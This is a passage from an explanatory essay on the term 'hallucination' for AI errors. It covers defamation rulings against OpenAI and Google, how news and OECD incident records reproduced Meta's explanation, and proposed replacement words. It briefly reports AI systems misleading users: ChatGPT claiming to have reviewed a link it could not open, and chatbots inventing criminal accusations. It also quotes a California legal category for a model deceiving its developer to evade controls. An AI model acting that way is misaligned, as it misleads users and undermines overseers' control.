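The warnings counted towards the first two grounds. Riehl had received general warnings when he signed up and in the terms of use, and there was another under the text box that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) quotes Cason as adding that ChatGPT had told him it could not open the link and had no information about the period when the foundation sued.

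Those two specific notices would be the most useful to a reader, because they explain why this answer could not be right. But ChatGPT undercut the notice about the link by claiming, one message later, to have reviewed the document. A user who knew less than Riehl might have concluded that the link had worked on the second attempt. ChatGPT mentioned its September 2021 cutoff only when Riehl asked for news reports, after it had already accused Walters.

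Riehl's disbelief was less firm than OpenAI made it sound. He had the real complaint and a press release about it, he knew who ran the foundation's finances, and ChatGPT had given him fictional answers before. But OpenAI conceded in a footnote that he had at one point suspected that ChatGPT had found a different lawsuit against Walters in files that were not public. PopSci's *Radio host sues ChatGPT developer over allegedly libelous claims* quotes him as saying that the level of detail "made me question what I thought I knew". He did not accept the accusation, but he did not dismiss it until he had searched the web and telephoned the head of the foundation. Cason's test allowed for this, since she asked whether a reasonable user would have believed the answer "without attempting to verify it".

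Walters objected that warnings should not be enough. He compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but …" (quoted in Law360, *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, 2025). The comparison is a good argument against relying on a general warning, because a gossip who says this before every story doesn't help listeners tell which stories are false. It is a weaker argument against the ruling, which also relied on the specific notices and on what Riehl already knew.

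Walters's lawyer also argued that a careful company would not release a system that makes up "random false statements about others", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*. Cason replied that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. Otherwise, she reasoned, OpenAI would be strictly liable, meaning liable for every error no matter how much care it took. To prove negligence, Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done differently, and he offered none. OpenAI's expert testified that all the major language models make such errors and that OpenAI led the industry in reducing them, and Walters did not rebut him.

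Kaplan's phrase "an industry-wide issue" may therefore be more useful to a company in an American court than it is as an explanation. If negligence means falling below the standards of one's profession, showing that the rest of the industry has the same problem helps a company's defense. Goldman points out that this test is weak because a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the standard it has to meet, while smaller competitors may struggle to reach it.

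Cason found no malice because nobody at OpenAI knew about the answer until Walters sued. She required evidence that someone there had reason to think this particular output was probably false, and general knowledge that ChatGPT makes mistakes was not enough.

It is uncertain how far the ruling protects other companies. AEI welcomes it because it rewards companies for issuing warnings and reducing errors, and gives journalists a reason to check what a chatbot tells them. But adding a warning costs much less than making a model more accurate. Goldman thinks such lawsuits are pointless if disclaimers alone can defeat them, though he also considers this case too weak to offer many lessons. The case involved one sceptical reader and a plaintiff who had lost nothing.

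### A Munich court and the links beside an Overview

A year later, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Germany, considered a similar defence for Google's AI Overviews, which come with links to web pages. On 28 May 2026, it ruled in favour of a publishing group and its subsidiary. When someone typed the name of the group's online shop, Verlagshaus24, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". On two days in January, searches for that combination produced Overviews that began with "Yes". These Overviews linked the shop to dubious practices, including subscription traps and unexpected bills for services such as business listings, sent on the pretext of phone calls that had never taken place.

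The source both Overviews cited was a law firm's warning about a different business, and it did not mention the publishers. Google's system seems to have treated two companies as one, much as it had done with several men called Andrew Johnson in 2024.

Under German law, a person can get an injunction against whoever unlawfully interferes with their rights, even if that party was not at fault. Ordinary search engines are partly exempt because they only help people find other people's pages. They have to act only when someone notifies them of an obvious violation. The court therefore had to decide whether an Overview was Google's own statement or a display of search results.

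The judges decided that the AI Overview was Google's own content. It answered the question in its own words and arranged the material under its own headings, such as typical tricks and what to do about them. Most importantly, it made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The judges added that search engines have their exemption because people could not use the internet without them, but that people can do without Overviews because the ordinary links already help them find what they need.

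Google argued that the links showed users where the information came from, and that users knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that people might be able to check an Overview against its links. They still rejected the defence, for two reasons:

- A reader's ability to discover that a statement is false does not normally free whoever made it from liability. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the front page. An Overview is also complete in itself, and nothing in these ones hinted that they might be unreliable.
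- Google had defended Overviews as useful. If everyone had to treat them as unreliable and open every link, much of that usefulness would disappear.

The first reason depends partly on what users saw. ChatGPT's warning appeared directly below the box where Riehl was typing, while Google put further information about Overviews behind a three-dot icon. The judges did not say whether a prominent warning on the Overview itself would have made a difference. The second reason applies to any product whose maker promotes it as a source of answers and then tells users not to rely on those answers.

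The judges also considered whether Google should have to check an Overview only after a complaint, but they did not need to decide, because the publishers had complained. On 2 February the publishers' lawyers wrote to Google, which replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and directed them to an online form, which the lawyers filled in. On 10 February a search still produced a similar Overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The judges thought that Google could have compared the Overview with its sources without contacting anyone, and found that it had not done so even after the complaints.

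By the time of the ruling, Google's system was producing different Overviews, some of which told readers not to confuse the shop with the dubious business. Google argued that there was no longer any danger of the claims being repeated. The judges disagreed, because Google had not signed a binding promise to stop and, by its own account, could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the claims again. The unpredictability of a language model thus counted against Google in Munich, although it had helped OpenAI in Georgia, where nobody at the company could have known what ChatGPT was about to write.

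The two outcomes conflict less than they seem to, because Walters had to prove fault to win damages, while the publishers did not have to prove it to get an order stopping Google. The Munich ruling is also only an interim injunction, so the publishers had to show that their case was credible but did not have to prove it fully. It exposes Google to fines of up to €250,000 for each violation and awards no damages. The publishers lost on two points, because they had not shown that a claim about their working with a debt collector was false, and because another statement they objected to did not appear in the Overviews.

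Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal. According to Ferra.ru's *Google обжалует решение суда ФРГ по ошибкам в ИИ-ответах* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, the company maintained that most Overviews are correct but conceded that some lose context or misinterpret web content. Two years earlier, Reid had named misreading as a cause of errors.

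Other German courts are divided. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an article by a law firm, describes a Berlin decision of 1 June, days after Munich's. The Berlin judges held that users understand AI summaries as drawn from other people's websites, and declined to treat the summaries as the search company's own commercial communication. The case was about trademarks and unfair competition, so it does not directly contradict Munich's ruling on reputation, but the Berlin judges' view of the ordinary user is quite different. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* lists decisions in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that lean towards Munich's view. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, whose ruling could bring the lower courts closer together.

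### Starbuck's complaints to Google

Google used the Walters ruling in its defence against Robby Starbuck, the activist whose lawsuit Blackburn had raised at the Senate hearing. One of Google's lawyers had also represented OpenAI in Georgia. On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*.

At this stage, an American judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether the plaintiff could win by proving them. In Delaware, the case can proceed if success is possible. Starbuck lists 22 false statements that he says Google's AI products made between 14 August and 17 October 2025, including that he had been accused of raping a minor, had a criminal record and had shot a man in the leg. Google did not claim that any of them were true. For the purposes of its motion, it also assumed that an AI's output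 can be defamatory, so Adams did not rule on that question.

Google argued that its warnings defeated the claim because no reasonable person who had seen them would rely on the answers, so there had been no "publication" in the legal sense, and because a company that warns its users is not acting with malice. But Starbuck's complaint did not mention any warnings, and Google had not put them in evidence. Google asked Adams to take notice of them anyway. She declined because she could not tell how prominent they had been, what they had said or whether the people who read the answers about Starbuck had seen them.

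She distinguished the Walters case on several points. Cason ruled after both sides had gathered evidence about the warnings and about Riehl, and Adams had no such evidence. Google read the Georgia decision as requiring the recipient to believe the false statement, but Delaware law has no such requirement. Walters had argued only that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could hallucinate, whereas Starbuck alleged that he had told Google about false statements before it made the ones he sued over.

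Starbuck's account of those complaints begins in December 2023, when he posted on X that Bard, then Google's chatbot, had falsely linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had just resigned. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the first of the 22 statements came two days after the second letter.

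Google objected that the letters had gone to its lawyers, not its engineers, and that Starbuck had not disclosed what they said. Adams noted that Google had not produced them either. She wrote that the letters might have identified the same false statements, and that the people responsible for the AI's output might have seen the letters and done nothing when they could have acted. If Starbuck proved this, it would be evidence of malice. He will need clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, of what particular people at Google knew.

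Other parts of his case look weaker. He alleges that Google's AI admitted that it gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google replied that he was asking the court to believe an AI that he accused of constantly making things up, and that manipulative questions had produced the admission of bias. Adams allowed both allegations to stand because she could not, at this stage, assume that the AI was wrong. But the AI's admissions are weak evidence unless Google's records support them. Grok had confidently supplied a supposed text of its own secret instructions, and a model with no access to usage figures can easily make up a precise number.

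The decision therefore only allows Starbuck to go on to gather evidence. Walters also got past this stage and lost sixteen months later. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes that an earlier suit by Starbuck, over a chatbot's claim that he had taken part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, settled after four months. This suit may also settle before the court rules on warnings.

### What a company knew, and when

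A company that calls false answers "a known issue" warns users to check its model's answers, but it also admits that it expected to publish false statements. In Georgia, the warning helped OpenAI's defense. The admission did not hurt it, because Judge Cason distinguished between knowing that some answers will be wrong and knowing that a particular answer is wrong.

A complaint can supply that more specific knowledge. The publishers' letter of 2 February gave Google reason to doubt a particular Overview, which is much more than users could learn from a general notice that AI makes mistakes. Starbuck's letters may have done the same, depending on what he wrote. Blackburn's letters to Google about Gemma identified the accusation the model had invented. If a model repeats a false statement after such notice, the company can still say that errors are a known issue, but it now knows more about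 that error than its users do.

Notice is useful only if the company can act on it. OpenAI's expert argued that nobody could check ChatGPT's answers for accuracy as it wrote them. That was plausible for a 2023 model that had no documents to compare its answers with, but it is less persuasive for Google's Overviews, which cite pages. Xu and colleagues, working outside Google, compared the claims in thousands of Overviews with their sources, so Google could presumably check a single one after a complaint. For answers that come from the model alone, a company could add a filter that blocks a reported accusation. A narrow filter will miss newly invented claims, of which Starbuck lists many, and a broad one will also block true answers about the same person.

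These rulings could also affect how companies write crisis statements. A lawyer who has read them might advise a client to warn everyone in general terms and admit as little as possible about particular errors. That advice is risky because, as Adams noted, courts have treated a refusal to retract a false statement as possible evidence of malice. In the Munich case, Google's later Overviews named the business that readers might confuse with the publisher's shop, which was more useful to them than a general warning.

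## How a company's word enters news reports and incident records

Walters's lawyers had the chat logs, and Google's files may still show what its staff knew about Starbuck. Researchers who count AI failures usually have only news articles, which often rely on what the company said.

In his statement about Meta AI, Kaplan gave a separate cause for each of three failures. He said that Meta had programmed the chatbot's refusals, that its denials were hallucinations, and that matching software had put a fact-check label on a genuine photograph.

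### What reporters kept

The Hindu's neutral report opened with Meta "blaming AI hallucinations" for the chatbot's false answer and denying bias. Its opening paragraphs do not mention the refusal rule. Futurism scorned the word as "a convenient and responsibility-dodging synonym for bullshitting", but also wrote that Kaplan had "squarely placed the blame" on the AI's tendency to hallucinate. Both outlets made hallucination Kaplan's main explanation, although he had used the word only for the chatbot's denials.

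This simplification was avoidable. The Decoder and Engadget both kept the refusal rule, and The Decoder also kept Meta's admission that it had acted too late. But Engadget added that AI models hallucinate because of factors such as inaccurate training data and difficulty combining several sources. Kaplan had named neither cause, and a reader could easily have taken them for Meta's diagnosis.

Other reports changed the facts. SiliconANGLE put the events in a different order from Kaplan. A news summary titled *Meta AI Misrepresents Trump Assassination Attempt* treated two systems as one, so that the AI that denied the shooting also appeared to have labelled a real photograph as doctored.

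On 7 August, Širovnik (2024), writing for the fact-checking site Logically Facts, cited a Business Insider test in which ChatGPT replied that there was "no evidence or credible reports" of the attempt on Trump's life. This supports Kaplan's claim that other companies had the same problem.

### How a language model wrote the OECD's entry

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how an event gets in:

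1. A news service groups articles about the same event.
2. Two OpenAI models decide whether the event was an incident, meaning that an AI system led to harm, a hazard, meaning that it plausibly could, or neither.
3. A third OpenAI model reads three of the articles, chosen by the rank of their outlets, and writes the title, the summary and the type of harm.
4. The monitor adds further articles for up to four days.

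The OECD does not independently verify the articles, and each entry carries a notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views. The OECD adopted this method in November 2024 and has also been applying it to older events, so a model probably wrote the Meta entry months after the shooting.

The OECD's *Meta AI Misinformation on Trump Assassination Attempt* classifies the case as "a clear AI system malfunction" and an instance of "hallucination" that "directly led to wrongful content removal". The table compares this wording with Kaplan's statement.

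| Kaplan's statement | The OECD's entry |
|---|---|
| Meta programmed the chatbot not to answer | Present, but only as a rule that the chatbot broke |
| The chatbot denied the shooting in "a small number of cases" | A "malfunction", with no indication of how often |
| Software put the wrong label on a real photograph | Absent, unless this is the "content removal" |
| Meta should have updated the answers sooner | Absent |

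Kaplan did not describe any removal of content. The model may have based that detail on the fact-check label, the refusals or users' complaints about censorship. If the three articles did not mention a removal either, the entry contains a hallucination in the older sense of a claim that the source documents do not support.

The entry makes a more serious mistake about what caused the harm. It describes the malfunction as violating users' access to information, but most users who got no information about the shooting had run into the refusal rule, a policy Meta had chosen and publicly admitted to.

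The monitor's wording also varies between similar cases. The OECD's definition of an incident covers the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system. The OECD's *Google Suspends Gemma AI After Defamation Incident Involving U.S. Senator* attributes the invented accusation against Blackburn to a malfunction. Its *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods*, which covers Starbuck's case, gives the system's "use" as the cause. Both entries concern Google models that allegedly made up crimes, and nothing publicly known about the causes justifies the difference. A count of malfunctions would include Blackburn's case but leave out Starbuck's.

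The Starbuck entry also presents as fact that Google's AI showed the false statements to millions of users. That figure probably comes from Starbuck's untested allegation that the AI itself had admitted it, so a public record of AI failures may now include a number that a chatbot invented.

Companies' corrections tend to arrive too late to be included in the monitor's summary of an event, which it generates when it adds the event. It is likely to file any article that appears after the four days as a separate event. Anthropic took about six weeks to change its explanation of its security incidents, so an entry written in the first few days would have kept the explanation that Anthropic later withdrew.

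### Bowker and Star: what a category does

Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, describe a classification as a set of boxes that people sort things into so they can do some kind of work. Ideally, the boxes follow one consistent principle, do not overlap and have room for everything. Bowker and Star, who study information systems, never found a classification in use that met all three requirements. Their main example is the International Classification of Diseases, the list that countries use to record causes of death.

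People can count only what they have categories for. A British table for 1650 recorded 31 deaths from wolves, but by 1948 the international list of causes of death had no category for wolves, so it could not record such deaths separately. Categories can also imply blame. The list once classed an adult's starvation as a misfortune and a child's as homicide.

The 1650 table put 696 deaths under "aged". Those people presumably died of many different diseases, which nobody can now recover from the table. A box marked "other" also hides the causes, as does "hallucination" when a database uses it for stale knowledge, bad search results and fabrications. The total may be right, but it is little help in deciding what to repair.

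Bowker and Star write that every category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They say this is unavoidable and not always bad, but dangerous because it is an ethical choice.

Once records depend on a category, it is hard to change. In 1997 the US government decided to let people choose more than one race on official forms. Bowker and Star put the cost at several million dollars or more. Several civil rights groups opposed the change because they feared losing distinctions that mattered for policy. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with AI. A list of technologies drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other", but revising the list would make old and new figures harder to compare.

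Researchers already build statistics on these records. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracks how the share of each changes. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, used 24 risk types from a list maintained at MIT to match 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator and see whether the companies had disclosed that type of risk. They group "false or misleading information" with system failures, but group harm to the information ecosystem with harms to society. Companies had disclosed the risk type for 67% of the system failures but only 2% of the harms to society. A chatbot's denial of an assassination attempt during an election campaign could reasonably be classed as either type, and the choice determines which figure it counts toward.

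The same study found that companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Most of the records therefore come from journalists and the public, and some kinds of failure attract far more of their attention than others. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an American chatbot that produces something shocking. The output goes viral, the company issues a public statement, and the incident is very likely to be recorded. A credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English will probably never appear in the databases. As a result, the databases best cover failures that a company has already named publicly.

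### Sorting by harm and sorting by cause

The AI Incident Database, an independent project that relies on volunteer submissions, hosts several classifications. Its founders assumed that reasonable people might classify the same incident differently.

One scheme for classifying entries in the AI Incident Database sorts them by cause. According to the database's *GMF* (goals, methods and failures) page, annotators should mark each technical cause as "known" (almost certain) or "potential" (probable), and must attach the passage of text that supports the label. *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a second scheme, which sorts by harm and separates harm that occurred from harm that might have. MIT's list of risk types is also in use, along with three broad fields on cause: whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the outcome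 was intended, and whether it happened before or after release. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of these schemes to the whole database.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "confabulation" in its 2024 guidance on generative AI to mean false content that a system presents with confidence. Like "hallucination", the term describes the output and does not identify the cause. The guidance is a list of risks to manage, not a form for reporting incidents.

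Two laws have reporting categories of their own. Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The company has two days to report the disruption of infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days for the rest. California's SB 53, which covers only the developers of the most advanced models, defines a "critical safety incident" by four events:

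- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) without permission, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

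Only the fourth can apply before anyone gets hurt. Developers must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York uses the same definition in a law that takes effect in 2027.

| Scheme | Sorts by | Who supplies the cause | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMF | Technical cause | Annotators, mostly from news reports | Voluntary; covers part of the database |
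| CSET's taxonomy | Harm | Nobody has to | Voluntary; covers part of the database |
| MIT's lists | Type of risk, with three broad fields on cause | Annotators or software, from how reports present it | Voluntary; covers part of the database |
| NIST's "confabulation" | Kind of output | Nobody | Voluntary guidance |
| EU "serious incident" | Harm | The company, in stages | Law, but with the main duties for many high-risk systems postponed |
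| SB 53 "critical safety incident" | Mostly harm, plus one kind of model behaviour | The developer | In force; no duty to publish reports |

The EU published amendments to the AI Act on 24 July 2026, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that they postpone the main obligations for one large group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The Act's reporting rules apply mostly to high-risk systems, so the delay probably narrows what they cover until then. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report to the EU's AI Office. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office also becomes the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include many chatbots.

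### The Meta case under two schemes

Neither law would have required a report on Meta AI's answers, even if both had been in force and applied to it, because nobody died, no infrastructure failed, and a breach of fundamental rights law would be hard to argue.

The AI Incident Database covers Meta AI and the shooting in *Incident 750*. The record is dated 22 July 2024, eight days before Kaplan's statement, and is based on one Washington Post article about several chatbots. Software classified it under MIT's lists as "false or misleading information", with AI as the responsible entity and no intent. That classification is reasonable for a chatbot that lacked the news that Biden had left the race, but it would be wrong for Meta's refusals, which people had intended.

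Here is one way to code the three failures from Kaplan's statement, first by MIT's risk types and then by GMF's causes.

| Failure | By risk type | By technical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | No clear fit, since a refusal asserts nothing false about the event | No technical failure, because the rule did what Meta wanted; perhaps "lack of transparency" for the misleading message |
| Denials | False or misleading information | Known: "misinformation generation hazard". Potential: "limited dataset" |
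| Label on the photograph | False or misleading information | Known: the software could not tell two nearly identical pictures apart |

Suppose an analyst in 2030 wants to know whether web search would have prevented failures like these. She could use the risk types to count the denials together with Gemma's accusations and Google's advice about glue, and see whether press reports of such cases had become more common. But she could not tell which failures a search would have prevented, and the refusals might be missing from the records.

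A reader of the GMF coding would learn that the cause of the denials was uncertain and that old training data was one possibility. If the annotator had attached Kaplan's statement that "we programmed it to simply not answer", the reader would also learn about the rule against answering. But she would learn little about how much harm the answers did, or whether the chatbot had searched the web, which Meta never disclosed.

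Even a scheme for classifying causes can include labels that only describe output. "Misinformation generation hazard" is among GMF's most common known failures, with 36 incidents, and it explains a false answer no better than "hallucination" does. MIT's field for the responsible entity records who or what a source presents as the main cause, so a company that blames its model can influence what gets recorded.

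### When nobody outside knows the cause

If outsiders don't know the cause, sorting by harm may be the honest choice. A voter who missed a deadline knows what happened to her, but she cannot know whether a search failed. An authority handling a power cut needs to know how many people are affected before it needs to know what went wrong in the software. A form that requires a cause within two days encourages guessing, and the company will probably guess in its own favour. Sidhu and colleagues see no conflict in keeping several taxonomies, because classifications by harm and by cause are used to answer different questions.

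There is good reason to record the harm first, but the record should also include the cause. Under the European Commission's template, the company reports early on what went wrong and the likely cause, then gives the definitive root cause in a final report. The OECD has proposed a more detailed form. Whoever files it states at the outset whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and can choose from options such as overreliance, misuse and "human error". Amazon could have ticked "human error" in December 2025 without explaining why an engineer's tool had permission to delete a live system.

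Public databases could borrow the Commission's approach by marking unknown causes as unknown, naming whoever proposed a cause, and dating every change. The Meta entry would list the cause as "hallucination, according to the company, 30 July 2024" and record the refusal rule separately. Someone would have to update the entry when a company revised its account, and volunteers may not have the time.

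The final reports under the European rules could contain much better information, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that the authorities have no mandate to combine them or share them with the public. So a regulator may learn the root cause of a failure while the company's first word for it stays in the public record.

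## The dispute over replacing the word "hallucination"

People who keep incident records could also stop using the word "hallucination". Critics have recommended this since 2023, objecting that the word implies perception, makes a false answer sound like a lapse in a machine that normally tells the truth, and moves the blame from the company to the machine. A new word may address one of these objections but not the others.

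### Chatbots don't perceive anything

The most thorough version of the complaint about perception comes from Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*. They treat "hallucination" as a metaphor, which is useful only if something familiar helps us understand something unfamiliar. In their view it fails for three reasons:

- Hallucinating is a conscious experience, and there is no evidence that chatbots have any.
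- It happens during perception, whereas a chatbot produces language, which cognitive scientists class as a kind of action.
- Experts disagree about what hallucinations are, so the familiar half of the metaphor is unclear too.

AI models' lack of consciousness is a weak reason on its own to replace the word "hallucination". A computer virus isn't alive, but the name helps people understand that it spreads. Experts' disagreement about what "hallucination" means is also a weak reason, because a metaphor needs only a rough shared idea. Pantsar and Fabry reply that ordinary people's ideas vary too, but the studies they cite are about other words, such as "pain" and "lying".

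A better objection is that hallucinating is a failure of perceiving, while a chatbot's failure is in what it writes. This applies at least to a chatbot that answers from its training alone. A product with retrieval takes in web pages before it writes, and it can misread them, as Google's did with the book chapter about Obama. "Misread" is also a metaphor from perception, and in that case it would direct an engineer to the right part of the system.

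The idea that models misperceive things could still do practical harm. An engineer who believes it might try to fix a model by giving it better input. But Joren and colleagues found that giving a model more text can also make it less likely to abstain from answering. Pantsar and Fabry worry more about users, some of whom may take "hallucination" literally and come to believe that chatbots have perceptions or even feelings. They base this worry on people's general tendency to see machines as human, not on research about the word itself.

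### Is a false answer a lapse?

Hicks, Humphries and Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argue that a chatbot is working as usual when it says something false. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they contrast ChatGPT with Macbeth, who sees a dagger in the air. The dagger is a breakdown because Macbeth's eyesight is normally reliable. ChatGPT, they say, only ever produces humanlike text, and nothing in the process checks whether it is true. *Humility and hallucinations* (2026), an opinion piece in the college newspaper The Bachelor, likewise argues that language models "always make stuff up" and that most of it happens to be true.

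One can accept these objections and still keep the word. KMWorld's *On Chat AI and BS* prefers "hallucination" but applies it to everything a language model produces. It compares a chatbot to someone who constantly hallucinates oases in a desert that sometimes has real ones.

These critics are right that the same loop produces true and false answers, but "happens to be true" goes too far. OpenAI's results on SimpleQA suggest that a model can behave differently when it is likely to be wrong. The newer of the two models gave almost as many right answers as the older one and far fewer wrong ones. If it had abstained at random, it should have lost about half of its right answers. The models differ in other ways, and the newer one may simply know more, but these figures are hard to reconcile with complete indifference to the truth.

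The complaint also gives little help with repairs. A description that fits every answer equally well can't explain why one of them was wrong.

### Who gets the blame

Hicks, Humphries and Slater also argue that attributing agency to a program may shift blame away from its users or programmers. Pantsar and Fabry suspect a commercial motive, though they offer no evidence of anyone's motives. They write that companies may not want to admit that mistakes are inevitable with the current technology, so "hallucination" may be a "sleight of hand" that hides a weakness in the product. The premise that mistakes are inevitable has also become doubtful, since Kalai and colleagues showed a year later that this is true only of base models. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, describes a related objection, that the word makes errors sound like an amusing quirk.

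The cases partly support this complaint. Some news reports reduced Kaplan's statement to its claim about hallucinations. But the word has not determined how courts ruled. The Munich judges held Google responsible for its Overviews, and OpenAI won in Georgia on other grounds. Amazon blamed "user error" rather than its AI, so a company can shift blame without the word "hallucination" and may prefer not to blame the machine.

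A lawyer who files a brief without checking the citations a chatbot supplied deserves blame, but a voter who asks a chatbot when the polls close has not been careless. Managers, rather than users or programmers, decide to release a model, as OpenAI's managers did with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

### Strategic polysemy and "glosslighting"

*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, by Travis LaCroix and Fintan Mallory of Durham University and Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face, argues chiefly that a word can help a company even if nobody chose it for that purpose. Polysemy means that one word has several related meanings. It is usually innocent, because speakers rarely need one precise sense to be understood. It becomes strategic when someone exploits the ambiguity, as in a pun or a hint that the speaker can later deny. The paper's example of such a hint is George W. Bush's criticism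 of the Supreme Court's Dred Scott decision. The criticism suggested that he was willing to see the abortion ruling Roe v. Wade overturned, though he had not mentioned abortion.

LaCroix and colleagues describe a practice in AI that they call "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight". Someone glosslights by using a technically redefined word that still evokes its familiar meaning, while remaining able to deny that meaning and fall back on the technical one. The familiar meaning of "hallucination" comes from psychology, and the technical one is a kind of statistical error. They cite a 2025 headline reporting a claim by Anthropic's chief executive that AI models hallucinate less than humans. Models don't hallucinate in the human sense, but the comparison sounds natural because people already know that sense of the word.

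An ambiguous word can mislead people without anyone intending to deceive them. It is enough that audiences understand the word differently and institutions reward the more exciting reading. LaCroix and colleagues compare this to political code words such as "inner city", which people can pass on without knowing that they are code.

Pantsar and Fabry still hold the speakers responsible, because the misunderstanding is foreseeable. They argue that researchers who reuse a loaded word could have coined a new one, and that scare quotes or a footnote do not excuse them. They point to OpenAI's report on GPT-4, where OpenAI concedes in a footnote that "hallucination" may suggest human qualities and give people the wrong idea of how the model learns, but continues to use the word.

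The paper is not quite consistent about intent. At one point it defines strategic polysemy as requiring that the speaker intend to communicate distinct senses, but elsewhere a foreseeable effect is enough. The looser definition is hard to test, because almost any everyday word that a commercial field borrows will reach several audiences and benefit somebody. The paper's list of loaded terms includes "attention", "learning" and "inference" as well as "hallucination".

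### How to tell glosslighting from ordinary borrowing

For the early years, ordinary borrowing is the better explanation. Tait in 1982 and the translation researchers in 2018 used "hallucination" to complain about programs, in writing meant for other specialists. If the use became strategic, it did so later, and several kinds of evidence would help to show it:

- A retreat. The company would use the broad sense in public and the narrow one when challenged. LaCroix and colleagues describe this possibility but name nobody who has done it with "hallucination". The nearest case in this history is Reid's claim that AI Overviews generally don't hallucinate. Readers who take the word to mean false answers would hear a claim about accuracy, whereas she meant that the model rarely makes things up. But she went on to explain how Overviews do go wrong, which would be an odd thing to do if she were relying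 on the confusion.
- Selective use. Kaplan explained the mislabelled photograph in detail but only named the chatbot's denials. If companies regularly kept the word for failures whose causes they knew and preferred not to discuss, ordinary borrowing would not explain it. Outsiders would need internal records to find out.
- A reason for keeping the word. OpenAI's footnote shows that it knew about the problem, but it may have kept "hallucination" because everyone else was using it. An email arguing that a plainer word would hurt sales would be much stronger evidence.
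- An effect on readers, which only experiments can measure.

### The proposed substitutes

Edwards, writing for the technology site Ars Technica in 2023, proposed "confabulation". People confabulate when they fill a gap in their memory convincingly, without meaning to deceive anyone. Pantsar and Fabry object that experts define this word in several ways too, and that a chatbot has no personal past to misremember. Still, filling a gap fairly describes how a model supplies a birthday it never learned, and the word does not imply that the model sees anything. It does little to assign blame, since a memory gap is usually nobody's fault. In the abstract of their paper as published in the journal *Synthese*, Pantsar and Fabry no longer list "confabulation" among the most popular metaphors.

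Hicks, Humphries and Slater prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who wants to hide the truth. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which is meant to mislead people about what the speaker is trying to do, from "soft" bullshit, which is not. They are confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind. Their case for the hard kind rests on ChatGPT's design, which they think deceives readers into believing that a being with intentions and beliefs wrote the text.

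Pantsar and Fabry reply that even the term "soft bullshit" treats ChatGPT as having an agenda. They add that the argument for "hard bullshit" shifts from the chatbot's intentions to its developers' intentions, which we can only speculate about. *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, in Times Higher Education, objects that the label rests on a misunderstanding of both the technology and Frankfurt, whose project was moral.

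Gunkel and Coghlan (2025) offer another reply, which Wyatt sets out in *Output first*. They argue that "bullshit" is as anthropomorphic as "hallucination". A human bullshitter could care about the truth but doesn't, and it is highly contentious whether a language model could care about anything. They add that models trained for correctness do seem to track the truth, and that a useful term should not apply to every answer. They don't reject metaphors altogether, and according to Osler, they consider "hallucination" and "confabulation" more apt than Frankfurt's "bullshit".

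This reply especially weakens the argument about blame. If attributing agency to a program is a mistake, calling the program a bullshitter repeats it. The Scientific American headline has the same problem, since it attributes the bullshitting to the AI.

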